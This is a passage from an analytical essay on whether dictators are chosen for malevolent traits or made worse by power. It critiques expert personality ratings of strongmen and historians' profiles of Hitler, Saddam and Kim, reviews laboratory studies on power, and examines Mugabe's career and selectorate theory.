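Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared 157 candidates who stood in 81 elections around the world between June 2016 and July 2019. In the week after each election, scholars of the country's politics received a questionnaire by email. About one in five answered, more than 1,800 in all, for an average of 6.3 raters per candidate.

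The scholars rated each candidate on the dark triad and the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They judged each trait using only two statements, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive", and scores ran from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Without asking the raters who was an autocrat, Nai and Toros then picked out 14 leaders whom journalists and political observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Jair Bolsonaro, Narendra Modi, Benjamin Netanyahu and Donald Trump.

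| Average rating (0–4) | 14 autocrats | 143 other candidates | 59 right-wing candidates among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness (1.17 against 1.79) and on emotional stability (1.60 against 2.26). All 14 were on the political right, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Every gap is smaller in that column, and the gap for Machiavellianism falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

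### How big the gap is

Nai and Toros report the gap in psychopathy as Cohen's *d* of 0.67, meaning that the two averages are 0.67 standard deviations apart. This is too low. According to a footnote, Nai and Toros calculated *d* as 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the test statistic and *df* the degrees of freedom. That shortcut works only for groups of equal size. For groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the formula is

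*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

With *t* = 4.20 and groups of 14 and 143, *d* is about 1.18. The average of only 14 people is noisy, so the gap must be larger to produce the same *t* than it would with bigger groups. The corrected figures are 1.01 for narcissism and 0.88 for Machiavellianism. In the comparison with right-wing candidates, they are 0.75 for psychopathy, 0.73 for narcissism and 0.58 for Machiavellianism.

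The figures the paper labels standard deviations also appear to be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average rather than the spread among individuals. For psychopathy they are 0.13 and 0.07. If those were standard deviations, a gap of 0.90 points would be more than ten standard deviations, and *t* would be around 40. Treating 0.07 as a standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 among the non-autocrats, which fits the corrected *d* fairly well.

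So the difference is larger than Nai and Toros claimed, but a sample of 14 people is too small to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the psychopathy gap is roughly 0.6 to 1.7 against all the other candidates and 0.2 to 1.3 against those on the right. If the true gap is in the middle of the second range and scores follow a bell curve, experts rate the average strongman as more psychopathic than about 77% of other right-wing candidates.

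### Who counted as an autocrat

Most of the 14 were not dictators in the strict sense of rulers whom nobody can block. Nikola Gruevski resigned as prime minister of Macedonia after a wiretapping scandal and later fled to Hungary. In Armenia, mass protests forced Serzh Sargsyan out six days after he took a new office. Heinz-Christian Strache was only vice-chancellor of Austria, and he lost that job over a video in which he seemed to offer government contracts for favourable press coverage. All 14 had stood in elections. The rulers of China and North Korea are missing because they never had to stand in one. So we can't use these ratings to check the earlier guess that violent routes to power select more strongly than elections do.

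Nai and Toros chose the 14 leaders by reputation. They say the leaders shared a bellicose approach to politics, threats against opponents, bad relations with the media and a wish to concentrate executive power. They mention that Modi presents himself as fearless and masculine, and cite a newspaper story about his appearance on a television survival show. Selecting leaders this way makes some of the results close to circular. One of the statements that measured low agreeableness was that the candidate is "critical, quarrelsome", and experts will naturally say that of politicians who were selected for picking fights. The result for psychopathy is less circular, since a combative, showy politician might still feel remorse.

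Another of their choices probably made the gap between strongmen and conventional conservatives look smaller. They counted as autocrats only leaders who had won national power, which excluded Marine Le Pen in France, Geert Wilders in the Netherlands and Alexander Gauland in Germany. The 14 autocrats and 143 others add up to all 157 candidates, so these three were apparently grouped with the ordinary right-wing candidates. If their personalities resemble the strongmen's, including them in that group narrowed the gap.

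The scores of individual autocrats and other candidates overlap considerably. Emmanuel Macron, who was not on the list of autocrats, scored above 3.5 on narcissism, as did Putin and Silvio Berlusconi. Trump had the highest narcissism score of all 157 candidates (3.91), but the result doesn't depend on him, because the other 13 autocrats still average 3.35.

### What might have biased the experts

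The raters leaned slightly to the left, with an average of 4.39 on a ten-point scale. We can calculate from the table that left-wing and centrist candidates averaged about 1.87 on psychopathy, while ordinary right-wing candidates averaged 2.55. That gap of 0.68 points is larger than the 0.50 points between the autocrats and the ordinary right-wing candidates. Either conservative politicians are a good deal more callous than progressive ones, or the experts are harsher about people they disagree with. A bias against everyone on the right would cancel out when we compare right-wing autocrats with other right-wing candidates. But scholars of democracy probably dislike strongmen more than they dislike ordinary conservatives, and that extra bias would remain.

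The raters' knowledge of what the leaders had done is a harder problem. Duterte made little secret of the extrajudicial killings in his war on drugs, and anyone rating his capacity for remorse would have had them in mind. Raters can reasonably infer callousness from killings, but the rating then can't be used as separate evidence about why he ordered them, because it mostly summarizes the same facts.

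Nai and Toros defend the ratings by pointing out that undergraduates gave similar ones and that newspapers described the candidates in similar terms. This agreement suggests that the experts weren't answering at random, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, since professors, students and journalists all draw on the same public image.

The experts also seem to have judged candidates largely on one overall impression. A single dimension accounted for 53% of the variation in the ratings, with the dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other. The gaps on the three dark-triad traits are therefore closer to one finding than three. However, the experts rated autocrats almost the same as other candidates on openness (1.93 against 1.97) and not significantly lower on conscientiousness, so dislike alone can't fully explain the ratings.

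### Profiles of Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and his colleagues have studied rulers who were clearly dictators. For *Understanding Madmen*, Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007) asked 19 academics who had published on Hitler or Nazi Germany to complete a 225-item psychiatric inventory on Hitler's behalf. Five did. Three others replied but declined, one because he doubted the study's validity and another because he felt he was guessing at too many of the answers.

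On the inventory's scales, the general population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. Hitler averaged 78 on the paranoid and antisocial scales, 77 on the narcissistic scale and 76 on the sadistic scale. The lowest sadism score any of the five gave him was 68.

The instructions asked the historians to describe Hitler between the age of 18 and his appointment as chancellor at 43. Being a dictator can't have caused the traits he had before he became one, so high scores for those years would favour selection over corruption. However, Coolidge and colleagues concede that the raters probably could not keep the earlier Hitler separate from the later one.

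The historians also agreed less than one would expect from the headline figure. The median correlation between two raters was 0.72 over all 38 scales in the inventory but only 0.55 over the 14 personality disorders, and one historian's pattern of scores barely matched those of three of his colleagues. They disagreed about which disorders were most pronounced, but all five agreed that Hitler was far from normal.

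A companion study of Saddam Hussein had better informants, 11 former Iraqi nationals who had known him for a median of 24 years. Their ratings gave him a score of 81 for sadism, about three standard deviations above average, and 79 for paranoia. Some of the informants may have had good reason to hate him.

*Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) assessed Kim, who ruled North Korea from 1994, using the ratings of a single anonymous South Korean psychiatrist who had published on North Korean politics. He scored Kim at 81 for sadism too. All three dictators scored highest on the same six scales: sadistic, paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic, schizoid (detached from other people) and schizotypal (odd in thought and behaviour). The rank order of Kim's 14 scores correlated at 0.76 with Hitler's and also at 0.76 with Saddam's.

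The similarity could mean that dictators share a personality, or that educated people share an idea of what a dictator is like and fill in the form to match. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to have similar informants complete the same inventory for elected leaders and milder autocrats. Coolidge and Segal also advise caution because they had a single informant and don't know how well an inventory with American norms applies to a North Korean.

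Kim inherited power, whereas Saddam rose through a violent party and helped to purge it. Their equal scores for sadism would therefore count against the selection argument if we took them at face value. But Kim's score came from one psychiatrist, who is at least as likely to have been rating Kim's regime as Kim himself.

Other attempts to profile dictators have the same weakness in a more obvious form. Coolidge and colleagues describe a "dangerous leader" profile that the psychologist John Mayer proposed in 1993, with criteria such as murdering rivals, condoning torture and censoring the press. Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of the criteria than Churchill, Eisenhower and the first President Bush did. That was bound to happen, because most of the criteria are things that dictators do. (All six leaders met the criterion of promoting a grand plan.)

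Some of Hitler's subordinates did take tests in person. According to Coolidge and colleagues, researchers who examined the inkblot tests of defendants at the Nuremberg trials found no shared pathological trait. The only striking similarity was high intelligence, with 17 of 21 defendants at or above the 95th percentile. This doesn't fit the view that the Nazi leaders were a collection of psychopaths. It is less of a problem for Hayek's view that such regimes promote people without scruples, since someone can lack scruples without showing any pathology on an inkblot test.

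### Biographies and hindsight

Biographers work from letters, orders and witnesses, which can provide details that no questionnaire would capture. Althaus and Baumann collect some of these details. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown again and again.

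Stories like these are better evidence of sadism than a death toll. Killing plotters may protect a ruler, but rewatching their deaths in private brings him no benefit except pleasure. However, the sources for these stories may be unreliable. After the war, Speer had strong reason to present himself as a decent man who had fallen in with a monster. The account of Mao's enjoyment comes from a very hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, and many specialists have criticised its use of evidence.

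Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that journalists and historians may see more signs of a malevolent personality in leaders who caused great harm, and overlook such signs in leaders who did more good. When a ruler has killed millions, people search his childhood for signs of cruelty, such as torturing animals. If a mild prime minister tortured animals as a boy, we might never hear about it. This bias would make dark traits appear linked to atrocities even if they weren't.

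Opinions of dictators from before their atrocities were widely known show how much reputation affects judgments of personality. Harry Truman said he thought Stalin would keep his agreements, though he may have said so for diplomatic reasons. Many Westerners admired Mao, partly because of Edgar Snow's flattering book *Red Star over China*. Beatrice and Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw were among the many intellectuals who praised dictators. Western admirers of the Soviet Union surveyed in 1935 might have described Stalin as a modest and conscientious public servant.

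Today's low opinion of Stalin isn't merely an effect of hindsight, because we know far more about him than the Webbs did, including things he wrote in private. But it is hard to separate this new information about him from our horror at the results of his rule.

One way to test personality profiles written from a distance is to look at those written before the outcome was known. Coolidge and colleagues describe two profiles of Hitler that psychologists wrote for American intelligence in 1943. Walter Langer thought suicide was Hitler's most plausible end, and Henry Murray predicted that he would kill himself when defeat became certain. They were right, so a profile from a distance can contain real information. But the two men used similar sources, and much of Hitler's conduct was already public by 1943. Murray also judged that Hitler's personality as a whole fell within the normal range, although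 he qualified this so heavily that it is hard to know what he meant.

A better test would be to have historians rate anonymised records of many rulers and their unsuccessful rivals, from before any of them held power, without knowing who won. Disguising famous people would be hard, but it might be possible for minor dictators.

### The autocrats who seem to have been better

Not all autocrats seem to have been malevolent. Althaus and Baumann note that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that the person in charge matters even when the ideology stays the same.

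Of the five rulers singled out as comparatively benevolent, only Atatürk came to power by leading an armed struggle. Marcus Aurelius became emperor through adoption, Franco named Juan Carlos as his successor, Gorbachev rose through the party ranks, and Lee Kuan Yew won elections. This is what we would expect if violent struggles for power select for ruthless leaders, but five hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

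Hindsight may make these men look better than they were, and others worse. Lee detained opponents without trial, and Atatürk's government put down Kurdish revolts with great loss of life. Being more benevolent than Hitler, Mao and Stalin is also a low bar. The examples refute the idea that autocratic power always goes to monsters, but we can't infer from them how common better autocrats are, because neither the list of good rulers nor the list of terrible ones is close to a random sample.

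### Are their compatriots any different?

Nai and Toros compared the scores of leaders from different countries, such as Duterte and Angela Merkel. If people in some countries have darker traits in general, that may explain some of the difference between leaders.

*Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes research by the psychologists Craig Neumann, Scott Barry Kaufman and Leanne ten Brinke. They analysed questionnaires from 247,981 people in 75 countries and classified the countries by two standard indices of democracy. People in autocracies scored higher on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while people in full democracies scored highest on measures such as faith in humanity. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for age, education and income, and when they left out countries with very large samples, such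 as the United States and Brazil.

In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) used data from nearly 2 million people in 183 countries. They found that the general dark factor, D, was higher where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had been worse about 20 years before. The University of Copenhagen (2025), where two of the researchers work, describes the link as clear but moderate.

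Suppose that dictators score one standard deviation higher on dark traits than elected leaders, and that citizens of dictatorships score 0.3 standard deviations higher than citizens of democracies. If elected leaders are typical of their own citizens, dictators would score only 0.7 standard deviations higher than their compatriots. This smaller gap is the one that matters if a compatriot would otherwise hold power.

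However, the dictator may be partly to blame for his compatriots' scores. In a country where people need bribes and lies to get a hospital bed, an honest respondent may have to agree that he has lied to get his way. Decades of informers and secret police could teach people to distrust strangers. If a ruler has made his people more callous, it would be wrong to call his own callousness normal just because it matches theirs.

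Neumann and his co-authors can't tell whether bad government makes people worse, worse people put up with bad government, or both, because their data come from a single point in time. Zettler and colleagues measured conditions before personality, which helps somewhat, but corrupt countries tend to stay corrupt for decades. Neumann's participants had also chosen to visit a personality-test website, and such people may be even less typical of their country in a poor autocracy than in Denmark.

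Democracies do not necessarily filter out politicians with malevolent traits. Neumann told Dolan that in his team's earlier work on US senators, those with malevolent traits had longer tenures, though those with benevolent traits co-sponsored more legislation.

### Values and manner

The dark triad is only a proxy for values, as the wording of the statements shows. Nai and Toros took these statements from a 12-item questionnaire called the Dirty Dozen. *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment*, a study that used the full scale, lists items such as wanting others' attention, having "used deceit or lied to get my way", and tending to "lack remorse". Of these, only lack of remorse comes close to being a value.

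Even so, the traits are associated with different values among ordinary people. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* summarises research in which people with high dark-triad scores cared more about power, achievement and pleasure, and less about benevolence and universalism (concern for everybody's welfare). The experts' ratings are therefore some evidence that strongmen have worse values than other politicians.

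For a rough estimate of the difference in values, suppose, as before, that dark traits correlate at 0.5 with bad values, and that strongmen's values differ from other politicians' only because of those traits. The gap of 0.75 standard deviations in psychopathy between the strongmen and other right-wing candidates then implies a gap of about 0.38 standard deviations in values, so the average strongman would have worse values than about 65% of those candidates. If half of the rated gap comes from the experts' dislike of strongmen and their knowledge of what these leaders had done, the figure falls to about 57%.

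These differences are modest, and they are between averages among elected politicians. Nai and Toros did not measure sadism, so we can't use their ratings to tell a leader who is indifferent to suffering from one who enjoys it. The numbers on sadism come from the profiles of Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il, whom Coolidge and his colleagues studied because they were already notorious.

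## Whether holding power makes people worse

Many of the strongmen whom experts rated as callous had already spent years in office, so the ratings can't show whether they were callous before they took power or became callous while holding it. The difference matters because if power makes people callous, it could affect even rulers who weren't selected for ruthlessness, such as heirs to a throne.

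People who say that power corrupts can mean several things. They may mean that it changes a ruler's values, so that a man who once wanted the poor to eat comes to want obedience for its own sake. They may mean that his values stay the same but power removes whatever stopped him from acting on the worse ones. Or they may mean that power changes only his beliefs and judgement, so that he still wants the poor to eat but now thinks his plans can't fail and his critics are traitors.

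For a ruler who began well, these explanations have different implications:

| What power does | Why he began well | If courts and rivals could stop him again | If he got honest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes his values | He meant it | He would behave better but still want bad things | Little would change |
| Removes restraints | He had to, at least in part | He would behave as he did at the start | Little would change |
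| Changes his beliefs and judgement | He meant it, and still does | Others could overrule his mistakes | He might correct himself, if he listened |

Strictly speaking, power corrupts people only if it changes their values, but its other effects could lead to such a change. A ruler who mistakes critics for traitors may have some of them shot, and afterwards find it more comfortable to believe that shooting critics is right. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes a laboratory study by Rustichini and Villeval, who found that people adjust their moral principles to their actions just as much as their actions to their principles.

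### Acton's letter

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887). Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, was writing to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed. He objected that Creighton had called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened, although they had built up a system of persecution and torture. Creighton had also argued that historians shouldn't look down on people in authority from a "pinnacle of conscious rectitude". Acton replied that any presumption should be against the powerful, and more strongly the more power they have, because no court will ever try them. He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence.

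This was a rule for judging historical figures, and Acton didn't explain how power makes people worse. His examples also can't tell us whether power corrupted these people, whether worse people were more likely to gain power, or whether power gave them more opportunities to do wrong. In notes for historians that accompany the letter, he says that the final judgement of a person depends on his worst action. By that standard, the powerful would look worse even if power had no effect on anyone's character. Suppose that a shopkeeper and a king would each order a murder on 1% of the occasions when it would profit them. If the shopkeeper meets one such occasion and the king meets fifty, the shopkeeper has a 1% chance of becoming a murderer and the king has about a 40% chance.

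Herbert Butterfield, in an essay in the online library Eliohs, pointed out that Acton's dictum might excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If holding power made him cruel, he seems less to blame. But his cruelty matters more than who is to blame for it, both for the people he rules and for the long-run future.

### How power might change behaviour

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed a mechanism, which Acton had not done. Their theory assumes that people have one set of tendencies for pursuing rewards (approach) and another for avoiding threats (inhibition). According to the theory, a person with power can get what he wants more easily and fewer people can punish him, which activates his approach tendencies. He then feels better, pays more attention to rewards, thinks more automatically and acts with less inhibition. A person with little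 power faces more threats and punishments, which activate inhibition. He feels worse, thinks more carefully, watches what other people want and holds back.

The theory also predicts that powerful people will come to see others as means to their own ends. A junior official has to notice his superior's moods, but the superior can safely ignore the official's. So the powerful may harm people through inattention rather than malice.

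Most of this concerns restraint and attention, and little of it implies that power changes what a person ultimately wants. Lower inhibition should also free kind impulses, so someone who wanted to pardon prisoners but feared looking weak would pardon more of them. Sturm and Antonakis (2013) reviewed the research in *Interpersonal Power* and concluded that power seems both to change people profoundly and to free them to express who they are.

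According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), Keltner later found that considerate people are more likely than bullies to gain power in many settings, because others prefer to give it to them, but that they become more self-regarding once they have it. That would fit a ruler who was considerate before taking power. The claim about who gains power is doubtful in a violent autocracy, where people can gain it through fear instead of goodwill, but the claim that power corrupts doesn't depend on how a ruler got it.

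### Giving people power in the laboratory

Experiments have a major advantage over biographies because researchers can assign power at random, so the people who get it start out no worse, on average, than the people who don't.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment of this sort, which David Kipnis ran in 1972. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise a simulated task and told half of them that they could raise pay, cut pay or transfer workers. Those students tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 16% of those attempts. The other students used persuasion every time, but they had no other way to influence their workers.

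Student supervisors with power rated their workers lower than those without power did, and those without power were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, 35% of the supervisors with power said yes, compared with 79% of those without. With 14 students in each group, that is about 5 compared with 11, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance on an exact test.

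These are mostly changes in belief, and some of them may have been reasonable. Someone who has offered a worker more money can't tell whether the worker would have worked hard without it. A dictator has this problem on a far larger scale. If everyone who disobeys him goes to prison, he never finds out who would have cooperated freely, and he may conclude that people respond only to force.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had participants play a version of the "dictator game" with real money. One player decides how to divide the money, and the others have no say. Despite the game's name, the players who decided were Swiss business students in their early twenties, and nobody called them dictators during the experiment.

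In the first of two studies, 162 students were randomly assigned to be leaders, and each made one anonymous decision. By default, a leader earned slightly more than his followers. He could instead give up a small amount to equalize the payments, or gain an extra 50 points while his followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some could also choose to gain 150 points while their followers lost 180 in total.

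| | Without the 150-point option | With the 150-point option |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The percentages are the predicted chances that a leader would make a choice that enriched him and left the group poorer overall.

The second study had 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% picked the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the 150-point option. Bendahan and colleagues found that, among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never made a selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

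So greater power caused worse conduct, but it's much less clear that it caused worse values. Adding followers made the harm to each one smaller, because the leader's 50 extra points now took 20 points from each of three people instead of 60 from one. The later option tripled the reward for selfishness. A leader who feels as bad about breaking the rule as about losing 100 points will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in his values. Bendahan and colleagues propose instead that power makes breaking a rule feel less bad, but even that would be a loss of restraint rather than a change in values. The timing fits the simpler explanation, that the incentives changed, fairly well. For leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, and to 39% when the largest reward became available.

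Mead et al. (2018) came closer to measuring a change in the person with an experiment on narcissism. They suspected that power corrupts people by making them feel entitled, especially if they have high testosterone. They told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, but made only half of them "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards (University of Melbourne, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*). They concluded that power inflates narcissism. Because everyone had heard the same praise, flattery can't explain the difference between the groups. Still, a person who has just become boss has some reason to expect special treatment, and a questionnaire during the session can't show whether the feeling would last or grow.

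### Whether good character protects people

In the second study by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders who had scored high on an honesty questionnaire some weeks earlier made fewer selfish choices at the start. But the researchers found no sign that these leaders resisted the effect of gaining power better than lower scorers did.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reached a more encouraging result. The study measured moral identity, which is how important it is to a person's view of himself to be caring, fair and so on. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, the participants were 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some wrote an essay about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. The undergraduates then shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could each take up to ten. Taking more improved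 a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery but left less in the common pool.

DeCelles and colleagues found that feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. They found the same pattern in a survey of working adults. Power also made people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a situation and the others less aware of it, which may explain the pattern. On this account, power amplifies the values people already have.

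Popular writers often make the same claim with examples. A Star Tribune column contrasted Richard Nixon, who admitted to questionable conduct while still a young lawyer, with Abraham Lincoln, who held weekly office hours for ordinary citizens as president. According to the column, Lincoln is hard to explain if power corrupts. But neither man had absolute power. Lincoln had to win re-election during a civil war, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would have done if nobody could remove him.

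I would give more weight to the finding that honesty didn't protect leaders from the effects of power than to the finding that moral identity did protect undergraduates, because the leaders controlled real money, while the undergraduates mostly recalled having power. But neither study was large enough to measure precisely how character changes the effect of power, so character may or may not protect people.

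### What has failed to replicate

Research on power shares the problems of much of social psychology. Having participants write about a time they held power is a form of priming, in which a small cue is supposed to alter later behaviour. Independent teams have mostly failed to reproduce well-known priming effects. In some preregistered studies, the standard power exercises didn't even make people feel more powerful. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

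Results about culture need similar caution. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less selfish. That would support the view that power brings out people's existing values. However, FORRT's *Culture and concepts of power*, a record of replication attempts, lists a failed replication of a related study by Torelli and Shavitt.

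Some of the best-known evidence is about social class rather than power. The first test Keltner describes in his Fair Observer article on Acton's thesis compares social classes, and poorer participants reported feeling compassion more often. He and his colleagues also published widely reported studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically. But when Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle examined large, mostly representative surveys in 2015, they found the reverse on several measures, with higher-class people more likely to volunteer and give to charity. Class is also a poor substitute for power, because being rich doesn't give someone the authority to have people arrested.

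MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and found none, so he ran a pilot. Participants used power in 1 of the 16 leadership attempts where they had institutional powers and 1 of the 12 where they didn't. The pilot is too small to overturn the original result, which also came from a very small experiment.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is weaker evidence that power makes people worse than its fame suggests. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become abusive. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* reports Maria Konnikova's argument that the guards were responding to the institution and to expectations about how guards behave. The article adds that a small group of young men can't represent the full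 range of human personality, and that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally.

Another difficulty is the choice of comparison. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues reviewed how experiments treat people with little power and people in neutral control groups in *Low power individuals in social power research*. If an experiment compares bosses only with subordinates, any difference might arise because subordination makes people more careful, while the bosses behave as they normally would.

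### From fifteen minutes to thirty-seven years

The first study by Bendahan and colleagues took about 15 minutes, while Robert Mugabe led Zimbabwe for 37 years. No experiment can measure the effect of holding power for that long, and extrapolating from a short one could underestimate or overestimate it. Small changes might accumulate as a ruler gets used to flattery and to each new abuse, or the novelty of power might wear off. The students also acted anonymously, whereas a ruler's subjects know who he is, and he may care what they or later generations think of him.

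Althaus and Baumann note that malevolent traits seem relatively stable over a lifetime, which is some reason to doubt that most people's values change drastically in middle age. But the people in such research live among friends, bosses and neighbours who can answer back, so we can't infer from it how stable a person would be after twenty years without anyone who could.

In 2009 the physician and former British foreign secretary David Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that leaders could acquire a "hubris syndrome" after years of power, especially if they had been very successful and faced few constraints. Its 14 symptoms include contempt for advice, excessive confidence, a tendency to identify oneself with the nation, and the belief that one answers only to history or God. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one of the five that don't also belong to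 a recognised personality disorder. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, Owen and Davidson concluded that a few had developed the syndrome, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

Most of the symptoms concern self-image and judgement. A leader could have all 14 and still want the best for his country, so hubris syndrome supports the claim that power distorts beliefs much more than the claim that it changes values. Owen and Davidson thought that the syndrome usually fades when the leader loses power, but that wouldn't help if a dictator never lost power.

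Like other diagnoses from a distance, Owen and Davidson's may owe a lot to hindsight, since a stubborn decision that looks like hubris after it fails might have looked like courage if it had succeeded. Age and exhaustion could also produce some of the symptoms. Because all the leaders had won power in democracies, the study doesn't show how common the syndrome is among dictators, although Owen and Davidson's account implies that it should be more common among them than among democratic leaders.

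### Mugabe under each explanation

Mugabe is a useful case because many people thought he began well. He had been a teacher, and the white-minority government of Rhodesia had imprisoned him for about ten years. When he won the election of 1980, he called for reconciliation, brought white politicians into his cabinet and expanded schools and clinics. Yet from 1983 his Fifth Brigade killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where a rival party had its base. After losing a constitutional referendum in 2000, he backed violent seizures of white-owned farms, and the economy collapsed. In 2008 he lost the first round of a presidential election, and his supporters attacked the opposition until its candidate withdrew. He stayed in power until the army removed him in 2017.

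If power changed Mugabe's values, he meant what he said in 1980 and gradually stopped caring. This is hard to believe as a full explanation because he arranged for North Korea to train the brigade within months of taking office. The massacres began less than three years after independence, when he was still a prime minister with fairly limited formal powers.

The dates fit the removal of restraints better than the idea that power gradually made Mugabe worse. In 1980 he needed foreign aid, white farmers and the cooperation of an army that had recently been fighting him. By 1983 he had a brigade of his own. On this reading, he was being prudent in 1980, and people mistook this for benevolence. He was already willing to use violence before he took office, having led a guerrilla movement that killed suspected collaborators. His worst periods of repression mostly came when a rival threatened his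 position, and the repression did not increase steadily with each year in office.

Distorted judgement fits the economic disaster best. Mugabe blamed hyperinflation on Western sanctions and treated the opposition as agents of Britain. He may have believed much of this, since fewer and fewer people around him could safely disagree. Distorted judgement is a poor explanation of the killings in Matabeleland. Armed dissidents operated in the region, some with South African support, but even an exaggerated fear of rebels doesn't explain killing so many unarmed villagers unless their lives counted for little to him.

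So his career is better evidence of lost restraint, with worsening judgement later on, than of a change of values. It doesn't rule out a change, because nobody has a reliable record of what he privately wanted in 1980 to compare with what he wanted in 2008.

### Why choosing a good person might not be enough

Selection and corruption require different precautions. If dictators are bad only because bad people win power, a country could in principle avoid the problem by giving absolute power to somebody good. But if power itself makes people much worse, that person may not stay good.

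How much it helps to choose rulers carefully depends on how power corrupts them. The most benevolent 10% of people average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that absolute power lowers everybody's benevolence by 2 standard deviations. An average member of that group would then end up 0.25 below the mean as a ruler, which is slightly worse than an ordinary citizen but far better than a randomly chosen ruler, who would on average end up 2 below it. If power instead brought every ruler to the same low level, choosing carefully would gain nothing in the long run. And if power exaggerated the traits rulers already had, as DeCelles and colleagues' results suggest, choosing carefully would matter even more than it does for ordinary jobs.

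Lost restraint creates a different problem, because the people choosing might not be able to recognise a good candidate. They can only see how he behaves while others can still punish or reward him. A trial period wouldn't help much, since a candidate who wants absolute power has good reason to behave well until he gets it.

Corruption also affects the comparison with elected leaders, who have less power, usually hold it for less time, and have people around them who can contradict them. Even a king who inherited his throne under a fixed rule, and began with better values than an elected president, could end his reign with worse ones. So could a citizen chosen by lottery to rule the world.

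## Whether dictators' deeds reveal their values

People know dictators mostly by what they have done, such as robbing the treasury, jailing critics and killing rivals. Many political scientists think it is hasty to infer terrible values from these acts, because a ruler who depends on a few generals may have to do such things to survive. If almost anybody in his position would act the same way, his record is weak evidence that his values differ from other people's.

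### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues developed the best-known version of this explanation, selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that every leader, elected or not, mainly wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader has to keep. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

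A leader can reward his coalition with private goods, such as cash and government contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend, and a clean water system would use all of it and be worth $500 to each citizen. If his coalition has 1,000 members, he could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer. If it has five million members, the money comes to only $200 each, so they prefer the water. The best choice switches at a coalition of two million. The leader's feelings about people without clean water don't affect this calculation.

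The size of the selectorate affects how much a dictator has to pay his supporters. Suppose that the coalition of 1,000 comes from a ruling party with 100,000 members. A rival may promise a coalition member the same million dollars, but once in power the rival can choose any 1,000 party members. If he chooses at random, someone who helped him has a 1% chance of being included. The dictator can therefore pay his supporters far less than $1 million each without losing them, and keep the rest. An elected leader has to offer more, because a voter who switches sides has a good chance of ending up in the rival's coalition.

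The same incentives lead to repression. A ruler who keeps a fortune for himself loses more by leaving office than a prime minister does, and people outside his coalition have more to gain from overthrowing him. His officers have privileges to protect, so they are more willing to shoot demonstrators.

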